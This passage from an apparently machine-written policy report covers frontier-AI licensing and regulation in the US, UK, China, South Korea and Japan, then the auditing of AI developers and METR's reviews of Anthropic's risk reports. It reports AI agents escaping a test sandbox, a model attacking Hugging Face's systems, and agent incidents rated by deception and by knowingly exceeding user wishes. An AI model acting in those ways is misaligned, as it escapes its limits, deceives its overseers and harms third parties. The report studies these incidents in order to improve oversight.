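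**Fear of retaliation** is harder to prove because it concerns executives' motives. Conner notes that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which he calls an implicit threat to every developer. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". But OpenAI had reportedly supported the draft order in May and had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so its cooperation began before the action against Anthropic. Fear better explains the strict terms OpenAI accepted than its decision to cooperate. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not government approval of each customer.

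Companies may also take part because it benefits them. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that trusted partners gain an advantage from early access. Reddy also notes that a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the standard by which others judge a company. A developer that stayed out could then look careless if its model caused harm.

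### Secrecy and accountability

Classifying the benchmark makes sense because, if the questions were public, developers could game the test and attackers might learn of flaws in systems that the government wants to protect. This does not explain why the framework is secret, since the order does not require officials to classify it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official, when asked about this, answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

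Smaller companies are affected first. If Northmere was not invited to the August meeting, it may not know whether its hacking model is covered, how officials would protect the model's weights, or whether customers could be barred from using it. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. Larger rivals that commented on a draft can plan their releases around the rules.

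Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, before an election, names one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's. He also warns that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. He does not claim that either has happened. If either did, the rejected organisation might never learn why, and a court would have no published criteria for judging the decision.

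Congress also lacks details about the testing, and several senators have written to the administration to ask for them. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that legislators consider whether testing should remain voluntary. Legislators cannot judge this well without knowing how many models officials have reviewed, what they found and whether any company changed a model as a result. The White House could publish all of that, along with the testing procedure and the names of the offices responsible, without revealing any test questions.

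Anthropic, whose customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also promised designated agencies earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power.

### Legal powers for the British institute

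The secrecy extends to allied governments. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is not known whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other countries. The answer matters particularly to Britain because UK AISI depends on American companies for most of the frontier models it tests.

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would write the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make UK AISI more independent of ministers. The government postponed the planned bill in 2025, which left the institute relying on developers' consent to test their models.

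Voluntary access has worked well with willing companies, as the long tests of Fable 5's safeguards suggest. It also lets engineers on both sides discuss problems openly, which they might do less if UK AISI could penalise the company. But a developer under commercial pressure can offer less time or a less revealing version of its model, and one that expects bad results can decline testing. Parliament could address this by giving the institute the right to test models but not the power to block them. It could, for example, set a minimum testing period and require developers to provide versions without safeguards.

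A British law would still have limited reach over companies based elsewhere. The American order of 12 June covered foreign users anywhere, so under its terms a British official would have needed the same licence as any other foreigner. Britain could require companies to give UK AISI access as a condition of selling a model in the country, but it could not compel the US government to issue the licence.

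## Regulation in China, South Korea and Japan

British and American officials mostly test frontier models that developers agree to share. China instead makes companies register public AI services, normally before launch. South Korea makes developers of the largest models manage severe risks and report to a ministry. Japan's law lets the government advise companies and ask for their cooperation, but the government now plans to add orders and penalties.

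### How registration works in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the registration system under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public. A company with such a service takes four steps:

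1. It assesses its training data, model and safeguards and writes up the results.
2. It sends the assessment and supporting documents, such as its list of blocked keywords, to the cyberspace office of its province, which can test the service itself.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC, which adds the service to a public list if it accepts the filing.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

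An app that uses an already filed model through an API needs only local registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describe this route as simpler.

The register has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them new that year. By 28 February 2026, there were 796 filed services and 481 locally registered apps. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are both on the list, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025).

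Article 17 does not explicitly require a company to complete its filing before launching a service. But Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the CAC may take down services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. App stores must check a service's compliance before listing it.

### What the Chinese tests measure

The CAC's reviewers have relied on a technical document from February 2024, the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it covers training data, the model, safeguards and the assessment itself. Its annex lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Other groups include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

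Under the 2024 document, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely political.

A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in the main test and still pass. That may be a sensible standard for offensive text, but a single correct answer about making a pathogen more contagious could cause a disaster. The tests also check a model's answers rather than its capabilities. If Northmere offered its hacking model as a public chatbot in China, the model could pass without anyone measuring how many working attacks it can produce.

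The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the misuse of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that late in 2025 the CAC pursued cases of missing labels and of sellers who used AI to impersonate public figures in live broadcasts.

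China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, it includes a general clause committing the government to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The clause gives regulators a basis for later rules on severe risks, but it does not specify which tests developers must run. The more specific new rules concern consumers. Companion chatbots that imitate people, for example, need a CAC security assessment once they have a million registered users.

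Chinese institutions have addressed loss of control over AI mainly in voluntary documents. Version 2.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which standards bodies published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, lists it as a risk. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for frontier developers with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

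Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference report of November 2026 recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as foreign researchers. The report shows that experts inside China's AI industry support a kind of testing that registration does not require, but it does not represent the Chinese government's position.

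### Does China already license frontier AI?

People often describe China's system as licensing, which is close to accurate for public chatbots. Chinese law calls the process a filing, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can refuse to list a service, and a company that launches it anyway may have it taken down.

China requires registration based on who can use a service and whether it might sway public opinion, not on how capable the underlying model is, so the requirement does not amount to licensing frontier models. The register's 796 services also far outnumber the world's frontier models. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Registration therefore gives the CAC no power to stop a training run, a company's internal use of a model or a service sold only abroad.

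A developer that posts its model's weights for download is not clearly offering a service to the public, so the Interim Measures give the CAC no obvious way to stop the release. If another Chinese company builds a public chatbot on those weights, it has to register the chatbot, but by then anyone abroad could have downloaded the weights. The state can also stop a release by means outside the registration system, such as export controls and informal pressure on executives.

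Criticism within China helped produce these limits. The first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. Chinese scholars and businesses objected that nobody could do this for so much data. The final text instead requires companies to take effective steps to improve data quality, and it adds the exclusion for work that does not reach the public. The exclusion saves laboratories from a political content review they have little need for, but it also exempts internal models, which outsiders know least about.

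### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It made the country the second jurisdiction after the EU with a comprehensive AI law, according to MLex. Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides its duties into three tracks:

- **Transparency.** Companies tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and they label generated content.
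- **High-impact AI.** This means AI that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. A company must check in advance whether its product belongs in this group, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If it does belong, the company needs a risk management plan, human supervision, protection for users and records of its safety measures.
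- **High-performance AI.** Under Article 32, developers above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the ministry.

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a powerful model that screens patients could fall under both sets of safety duties. The threshold for Article 32 is 10²⁶ FLOP (AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*), the same figure that California and New York use. Northmere's hacking model is well below that threshold.

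The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. Companies can be fined for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required local representative, refusing an inspection or ignoring a corrective order, according to AlgeriaTech and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Poor safety work is not itself grounds for a fine, so a developer that neglected Article 32 would apparently pay nothing unless it refused a ministry order to improve. The ministry can also suspend a dangerous service, which is a much stronger threat than the fine.

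### The Korean grace period

The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. AlgeriaTech stresses that the ministry kept all its powers to inspect and give orders, but the US International Trade Administration reports that it will generally defer investigations except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. The ministry has also published guidelines and opened a help desk for companies.

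IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government used the detailed rules to neutralise the law by postponing its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents that say the grace period's effect is "identical to a regulatory moratorium". But when the government settled the rules in December 2025, it rejected critics' calls to suspend the duties themselves, as reported in Yoo (2025), *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Companies have therefore had to comply since January, but face little risk of punishment if they do not.

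Korean legislators were already trying to change the law, proposing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (An Se-jun, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues argue that the Act lacks a proper system for high-risk models. Their bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, which could cover a model like Northmere's despite its modest compute. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do.

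Other bills reflect complaints from business and labour. One would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction. Jeon Jong-deok of the left-wing Progressive Party wants the high-impact rules to cover AI that assigns or manages workers, because the Act covers hiring but not what happens afterwards.

### Japan's law of guidance and cooperation

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote research and use. *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) notes that only one of the law's 28 articles, Article 7, really addresses companies. In the official translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), that article requires businesses to "cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government", but there is no penalty for refusing.

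The government's main tool is Article 16, which lets officials collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Commentators often add publicly naming companies to this list. The article does not mention naming, but it allows the government to provide information and take "other necessary measures", and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* concludes that officials may disclose information publicly. Naming could work well against a company that depends on its reputation with Japanese customers, but less well against a foreign developer with few customers in Japan.

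Most of the detail is in guidelines. The government adopted one set under the Act in December 2025 and updated a separate set for businesses in March 2026. Companies can follow both without waiting for new legislation, but nobody can fine them for ignoring either.

In the approach's first year, some companies did not cooperate with officials' surveys under Article 16, according to a government working group's outline of 18 November 2026, reported in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). The outline does not name the companies. This was a clear failure, and it undermines the rest of the system because a regulator that cannot get answers has little to base its guidance on.

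### Japan's planned penalties

On 27 November, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill to strengthen the country's AI law. It would require providers of advanced AI to guard against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and would let the government issue orders and punish companies that disobey them (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026)). The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to parliament.

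The bill would cover high-performance services that could cause serious incidents and have a certain number of users in Japan, wherever the provider is based. Companies would have to make their models refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevent the models from breaking into other companies' servers. If a provider's measures were inadequate, the government would recommend changes, then order them, and only then impose a penalty, according to a Kyodo report relayed by Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and mentions inspections and prison terms of up to a year.

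The working group chose these gradual steps deliberately. Its outline rejects direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI and recommends punishing only those that defy a request or an order. This lets companies correct honest mistakes, but it also means that a careless company faces no penalty for its first serious failure if it cooperates afterwards.

Developers disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary measures were insufficient and supported mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted governments to accept one another's evaluations, so that a developer could test a model once and report once. Google asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before a model is offered, and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in the country. Google's proposal would reduce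 paperwork, but officials would not hear about near misses. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not apply to foreign providers would burden only domestic companies.

Japanese businesses have also criticised the process. *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), a submission by the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on its 2026 AI plan. The association asked for about a month. The government's earlier consultation on the report that preceded the 2025 law lasted about four weeks and drew 4,557 comments (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025)).

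### Who must tell whom, and when

| Law | Who must ask or tell whom | When | Must the launch wait for an official answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider of a systemic-risk model notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold | No |
| China's Interim Measures | The provider of a public AI service files with its provincial cyberspace office, which passes the filing to the CAC | In practice, before launch | In practice, yes |
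| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP sends the ministry the results of its safety work | After doing the work, which continues throughout the system's life | No |
| Japan's 2025 law | The government asks companies for information and cooperation | Whenever it chooses | No |
| Japan's planned revision | The provider of a high-performance service reports serious incidents to the government and answers its requests | After an incident or a request | No |

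None of the three Asian systems clearly covers a model like OpenAI's IM1, which attacked Hugging Face without ever going on sale. China's registration rules exclude it because the public could not use it. South Korea's safety duties last for a system's whole life, but Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes them as applying when a company offers AI to others. Japan's planned rule against breaking into other companies' servers fits the incident best. The outline applies the rule to companies that provide services in Japan, but does not settle whether they must also control models they keep to themselves.

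## Who should audit AI developers

South Korea's ministry receives the results of a developer's safety work, and the EU's AI Office receives Model Reports. Companies write both accounts, and regulators have few staff to check them. Auditors could do this, and they might be government inspectors, commercial firms, non-profits or government-approved private bodies.

### What counts as an audit

For Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a frontier developer has two parts. Outsiders rigorously verify what the company claims about safety and security, and they evaluate how its systems and practices measure up to relevant standards. These standards can be the company's own policies, the law or industry best practice. Both the verification and the evaluation depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

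People often use "audit" for other kinds of work:

- **Evaluation** measures only the model. A team can count how many working attacks Northmere's model produces without knowing who is able to copy its weights.
- **Red-teaming** means playing the attacker to find flaws, for example by trying to get past the model's safeguards. It produces a list of weaknesses, not a judgement on whether the company meets a standard.
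- **Certification** is a formal declaration that a product or company meets a standard. It often follows an audit, but an auditor can also write a critical report that leads to no certificate.
- **Inspection** relies on legal powers, while an auditor usually sees only what a contract allows.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A test of IM1 alone would not have exposed the weak test environment that its agents escaped.

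### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels would distinguish, for example, an auditor who found no serious problems after a week with a model from one who found none after a year inside the company. Auditors need more access at each higher level, which may include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

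| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access and much information from the company | Properties of a particular system, if that information is accurate | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
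| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up even if the company were dishonest | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

At AAL-1, Northmere's auditor might repeat the hundred-program test but take the company's word that the version tested is the one it will sell. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare that version with internal records and ask the engineers. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out a second, more dangerous model on undisclosed chips, which would require trustworthy records of how all the company's chips had been used. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the two highest levels possible.

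Today's audits therefore cannot rule out that a determined developer is lying. This matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked the evidence of their models' break-ins in 2026, and an AAL-2 auditor could plausibly have found it.

### The case for private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues recommend that commercial and non-profit auditors audit AI developers and that a public body hold these auditors to a standard. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that could be hired as auditors, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so the recommendation would benefit some of their employers. Some premises of the argument are stronger than others.

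The case for auditing begins with the claim that publication alone cannot justify trust in a developer, because much of the evidence is confidential or too technical for the public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgements. If auditors see the evidence and publish only a verdict, other researchers cannot find mistakes in their reasoning. Both points can be right, since Northmere has good reason to hide how it protects its weights but much less reason to hide how it estimated the risk of an attack.

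The next premise, that companies should not check their own work, has strong support. METR (2026), an outsider with no stake in the report's conclusion, reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", in what looks like an honest mistake. The survey was important evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that its models could not yet automate research.

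Another premise of the argument is that governments lack the skill, staff and flexibility to do all the auditing themselves. UK AISI is a counterexample on skill, since its tests of frontier models are among the most detailed published. Governments do lack staff for now, but private auditors recruit from the same small group of experts. The shortage is also partly a budget choice, since governments could hire more of these experts by paying more. President Trump raised a more basic difficulty when he told reporters, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that it was very hard for someone from outside to get into such complex models. METR's reviews suggest that outsiders can do it if companies give them access.

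Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already share secrets with financial auditors, testing laboratories and security specialists under controlled terms. This is good evidence that the confidentiality problem can be solved, but weaker evidence that AI audits will work, because accountants have had generations to agree on what they are measuring. An accountant can compare reported sales with bank statements, for example. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to undermine human control, and that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify.

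Cotra's objection limits what auditors can do now more than any other objection does. Auditors can already check factual claims, such as which version Northmere tested or who can copy its weights, but they can offer only an informed opinion on a claim that the risk of catastrophe is low. An audit report should separate such opinions from the facts, or readers may trust both equally.

### Comparing the candidates

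An independent verification organisation is a private body that government approves to check developers against safety standards. Ball proposes a similar system of private governance under public supervision. The table compares these organisations with the other candidates.

| | Skill | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | High in a few institutes, thin elsewhere | The law can compel it | No need for the company's money, but exposed to politics | Slow hiring and formal procedures | Orders and fines, where the law provides them |
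| Commercial firms | Strong on security and company controls, less proven on dangerous capabilities | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Can add staff quickly | Can refuse to give a favourable opinion |
| Non-profits | Strong on dangerous capabilities, but few people | By invitation | Some work unpaid, but may have close social ties to developers | Fast on narrow questions | Can publish, if the terms allow it |
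| Verification organisations | As high as the approval process demands | Government could make it a condition of approval | Answer to government, but may compete for developers' business | Depends on how many gain approval | Can withhold verification, which matters if the law rewards it |

Government inspectors have the clearest advantage in access and power, because private auditors cannot compel a company to hand over a model's weights or fine it for refusing. But government inspectors are exposed to politics. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might reasonably fear that officials with full access to its systems would use what they learned against it in a similar dispute.

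Non-profits have done much of the most thorough auditing so far, but they depend on the companies' consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the embedded evaluators that his company promised in September to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that the non-profit has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Bank supervisors are public officials whom the bank cannot remove.

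Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. The criticism is fair, but most of the experts in this field know one another, so strict rules could disqualify many of the people who are able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor, in either direction.

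Verification organisations could combine private skill with public authority, but their quality would depend on the approval process. If a government approved several and let developers choose among them, developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient, and the others would have a reason to lower their standards to compete. The government would have to watch for this and withdraw approval from organisations that passed weak safety work.

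Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate in which 20 organisations say they want government to set the standards but do not specify who should carry out the audits. Separating the two tasks is sensible, because setting the standard involves a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, while checking a company against it is mainly technical work.

### Who chooses and pays

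In many industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks.

Suppose Northmere pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for another five years. A damning report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, at an expected cost to the auditor of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million. If the auditor softens the report, there is a 5% chance of being found out, which would cost $20 million in fines and lost clients. That is an expected cost of 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, so the auditor can expect to be $4 million better off by softening the report.

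Spot checks could give the auditor a financial reason to be honest. If they raised the chance of discovery to 30%, softening the report would cost the auditor $6 million on average, more than it would lose by being honest. Alternatively, a public body could appoint the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. Northmere could not then dismiss the auditor for reporting bad news, so the auditor would lose no money by being honest.

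An unpaid auditor has no fees to lose but may still want to keep its access. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, but Anthropic could have declined to invite METR back. Payment can also be indirect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it names, the consulting firm Accenture, agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models. A public register of auditors' interests should include this kind of relationship, even though it does not prove that Accenture will be lenient.

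### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly placed about half in a new system and left the others to choose and pay their auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

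1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust and soot), while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

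Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator was most likely to act against them once it received accurate reports.

The researchers chose at random which plants the new rules applied to, so the rules almost certainly caused these improvements. It is less clear which rule mattered most, since most of the changes took effect together.

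The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI, because auditors in any industry want to keep their clients. As a close equivalent to the spot checks, a second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the same model, and the public body could pay the auditor more if the results matched.

Other features of the experiment will be harder to copy. An engineer can measure the dust from a chimney again and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and get different results, so a mismatch would not always mean that the first auditor was careless or dishonest. Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many plants. There are only five to ten frontier developers and perhaps as few capable auditors, so a developer could get to know all the auditors within a few years. Each new auditor with deep access also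 adds someone who might leak the company's secrets.

Gujarat's auditors mostly knew the truth or could easily have found it out, but AI auditors may be honest and well paid and still miss a dangerous ability because nobody knows how to look for it. Better incentives are worth having, but they would not resolve Cotra's objection about methods.

### An auditor of auditors

Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after auditors approved the fraudulent accounts of Enron, an energy company that then collapsed. It registers accounting firms, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.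 The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, appoints its members and approves its rules.

An AI version would also write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation to have tiers and specialities, so a firm might qualify to audit Northmere's computer security but not its tests for biological weapons. New auditors could then enter the market with narrow permissions, whereas a single standard would either exclude most candidates or be too loose to mean much.

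The PCAOB's record is a warning as well as a model:

- **It did not change who pays.** Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of the board now makes the choice instead of the managers.
- **Many audits remain poor.** In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The PCAOB picks many riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.
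- **Staff moved between the two sides.** The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.
- **It is politically vulnerable.** In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.
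- **Foreign governments can obstruct it.** Until 2022, Chinese authorities prevented full inspections of accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

The model is still useful despite these weaknesses, since nobody would know that so many audits were deficient if the PCAOB had not inspected them. But the weaknesses suggest two changes for AI. The body should assign auditors or at least control their pay, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and it should limit its staff's freedom to join the firms they inspect. Its job would also be harder at first than the PCAOB's was, because it would have to develop AI auditing methods while judging whether others had applied them well.

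The United States has no such body for AI. When the companies signed the White House accord in September, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could accredit auditors, but the deadlines that companies accepted in December include no step towards accreditation.

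### METR's review of October 2026

METR's work at Anthropic is the best public evidence of what outside reviewers can achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developers did not intend. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's views that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would prevent much of the harm that misalignment might cause.

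Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had accepted the task before Anthropic offered METR wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

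Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If a model is safe because it is well aligned and closely watched, a more capable successor may be safe too. But if it is safe mainly because it lacks the capability to do enough damage, the conclusion no longer holds once a successor has that capability. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption stops being true. In this case, the assumption about limited capability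 may not stay true for long.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report now know METR's view, but they still cannot examine the examples and judge for themselves.

Jurkovic and colleagues had little access by the standards of the assurance levels, relying almost entirely on a document Anthropic wrote, but they still found weaknesses in the argument that were not apparent from Anthropic's public report. This suggests that even a modest review is worth having. It also shows how much such a review depends on the company's candour, because METR could criticise only what Anthropic had put in the internal report.

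### Reviews with deeper access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

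The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Audits should make this kind of disagreement public, because a safety framework works only if the company notices when a model reaches a threshold.

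Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept the right to redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

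Readers therefore know roughly what kind of information is missing. This is much better than silent editing, and Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a leading developer speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But the redactions seriously limit outside review, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and outside experts cannot test the one METR chose. A public body, such as an auditor of auditors, could provide a second opinion if it received the unredacted report, without revealing the details to competitors.

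In earlier reviews, METR also accepted a company's conclusion but criticised the reasoning. In its review of the February report on automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also criticised the staff survey for its small sample and Anthropic's framing of the questions. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough.

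Although METR has always ended up agreeing with Anthropic, it has published criticisms that embarrassed the company, and the risk from these models may really have been low. A sceptic could attribute the agreement to politeness towards its host. A better test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

METR also ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside a company might escape its control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes incidents that the group rated by how deceptive the agents had been and how far they had knowingly exceeded what the user wanted. The assessment period ended on 16 March, about ten weeks before the sandbox escape at OpenAI in May, so the pilot could not have caught it. A review of such a short period offers little protection after the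 period ends.

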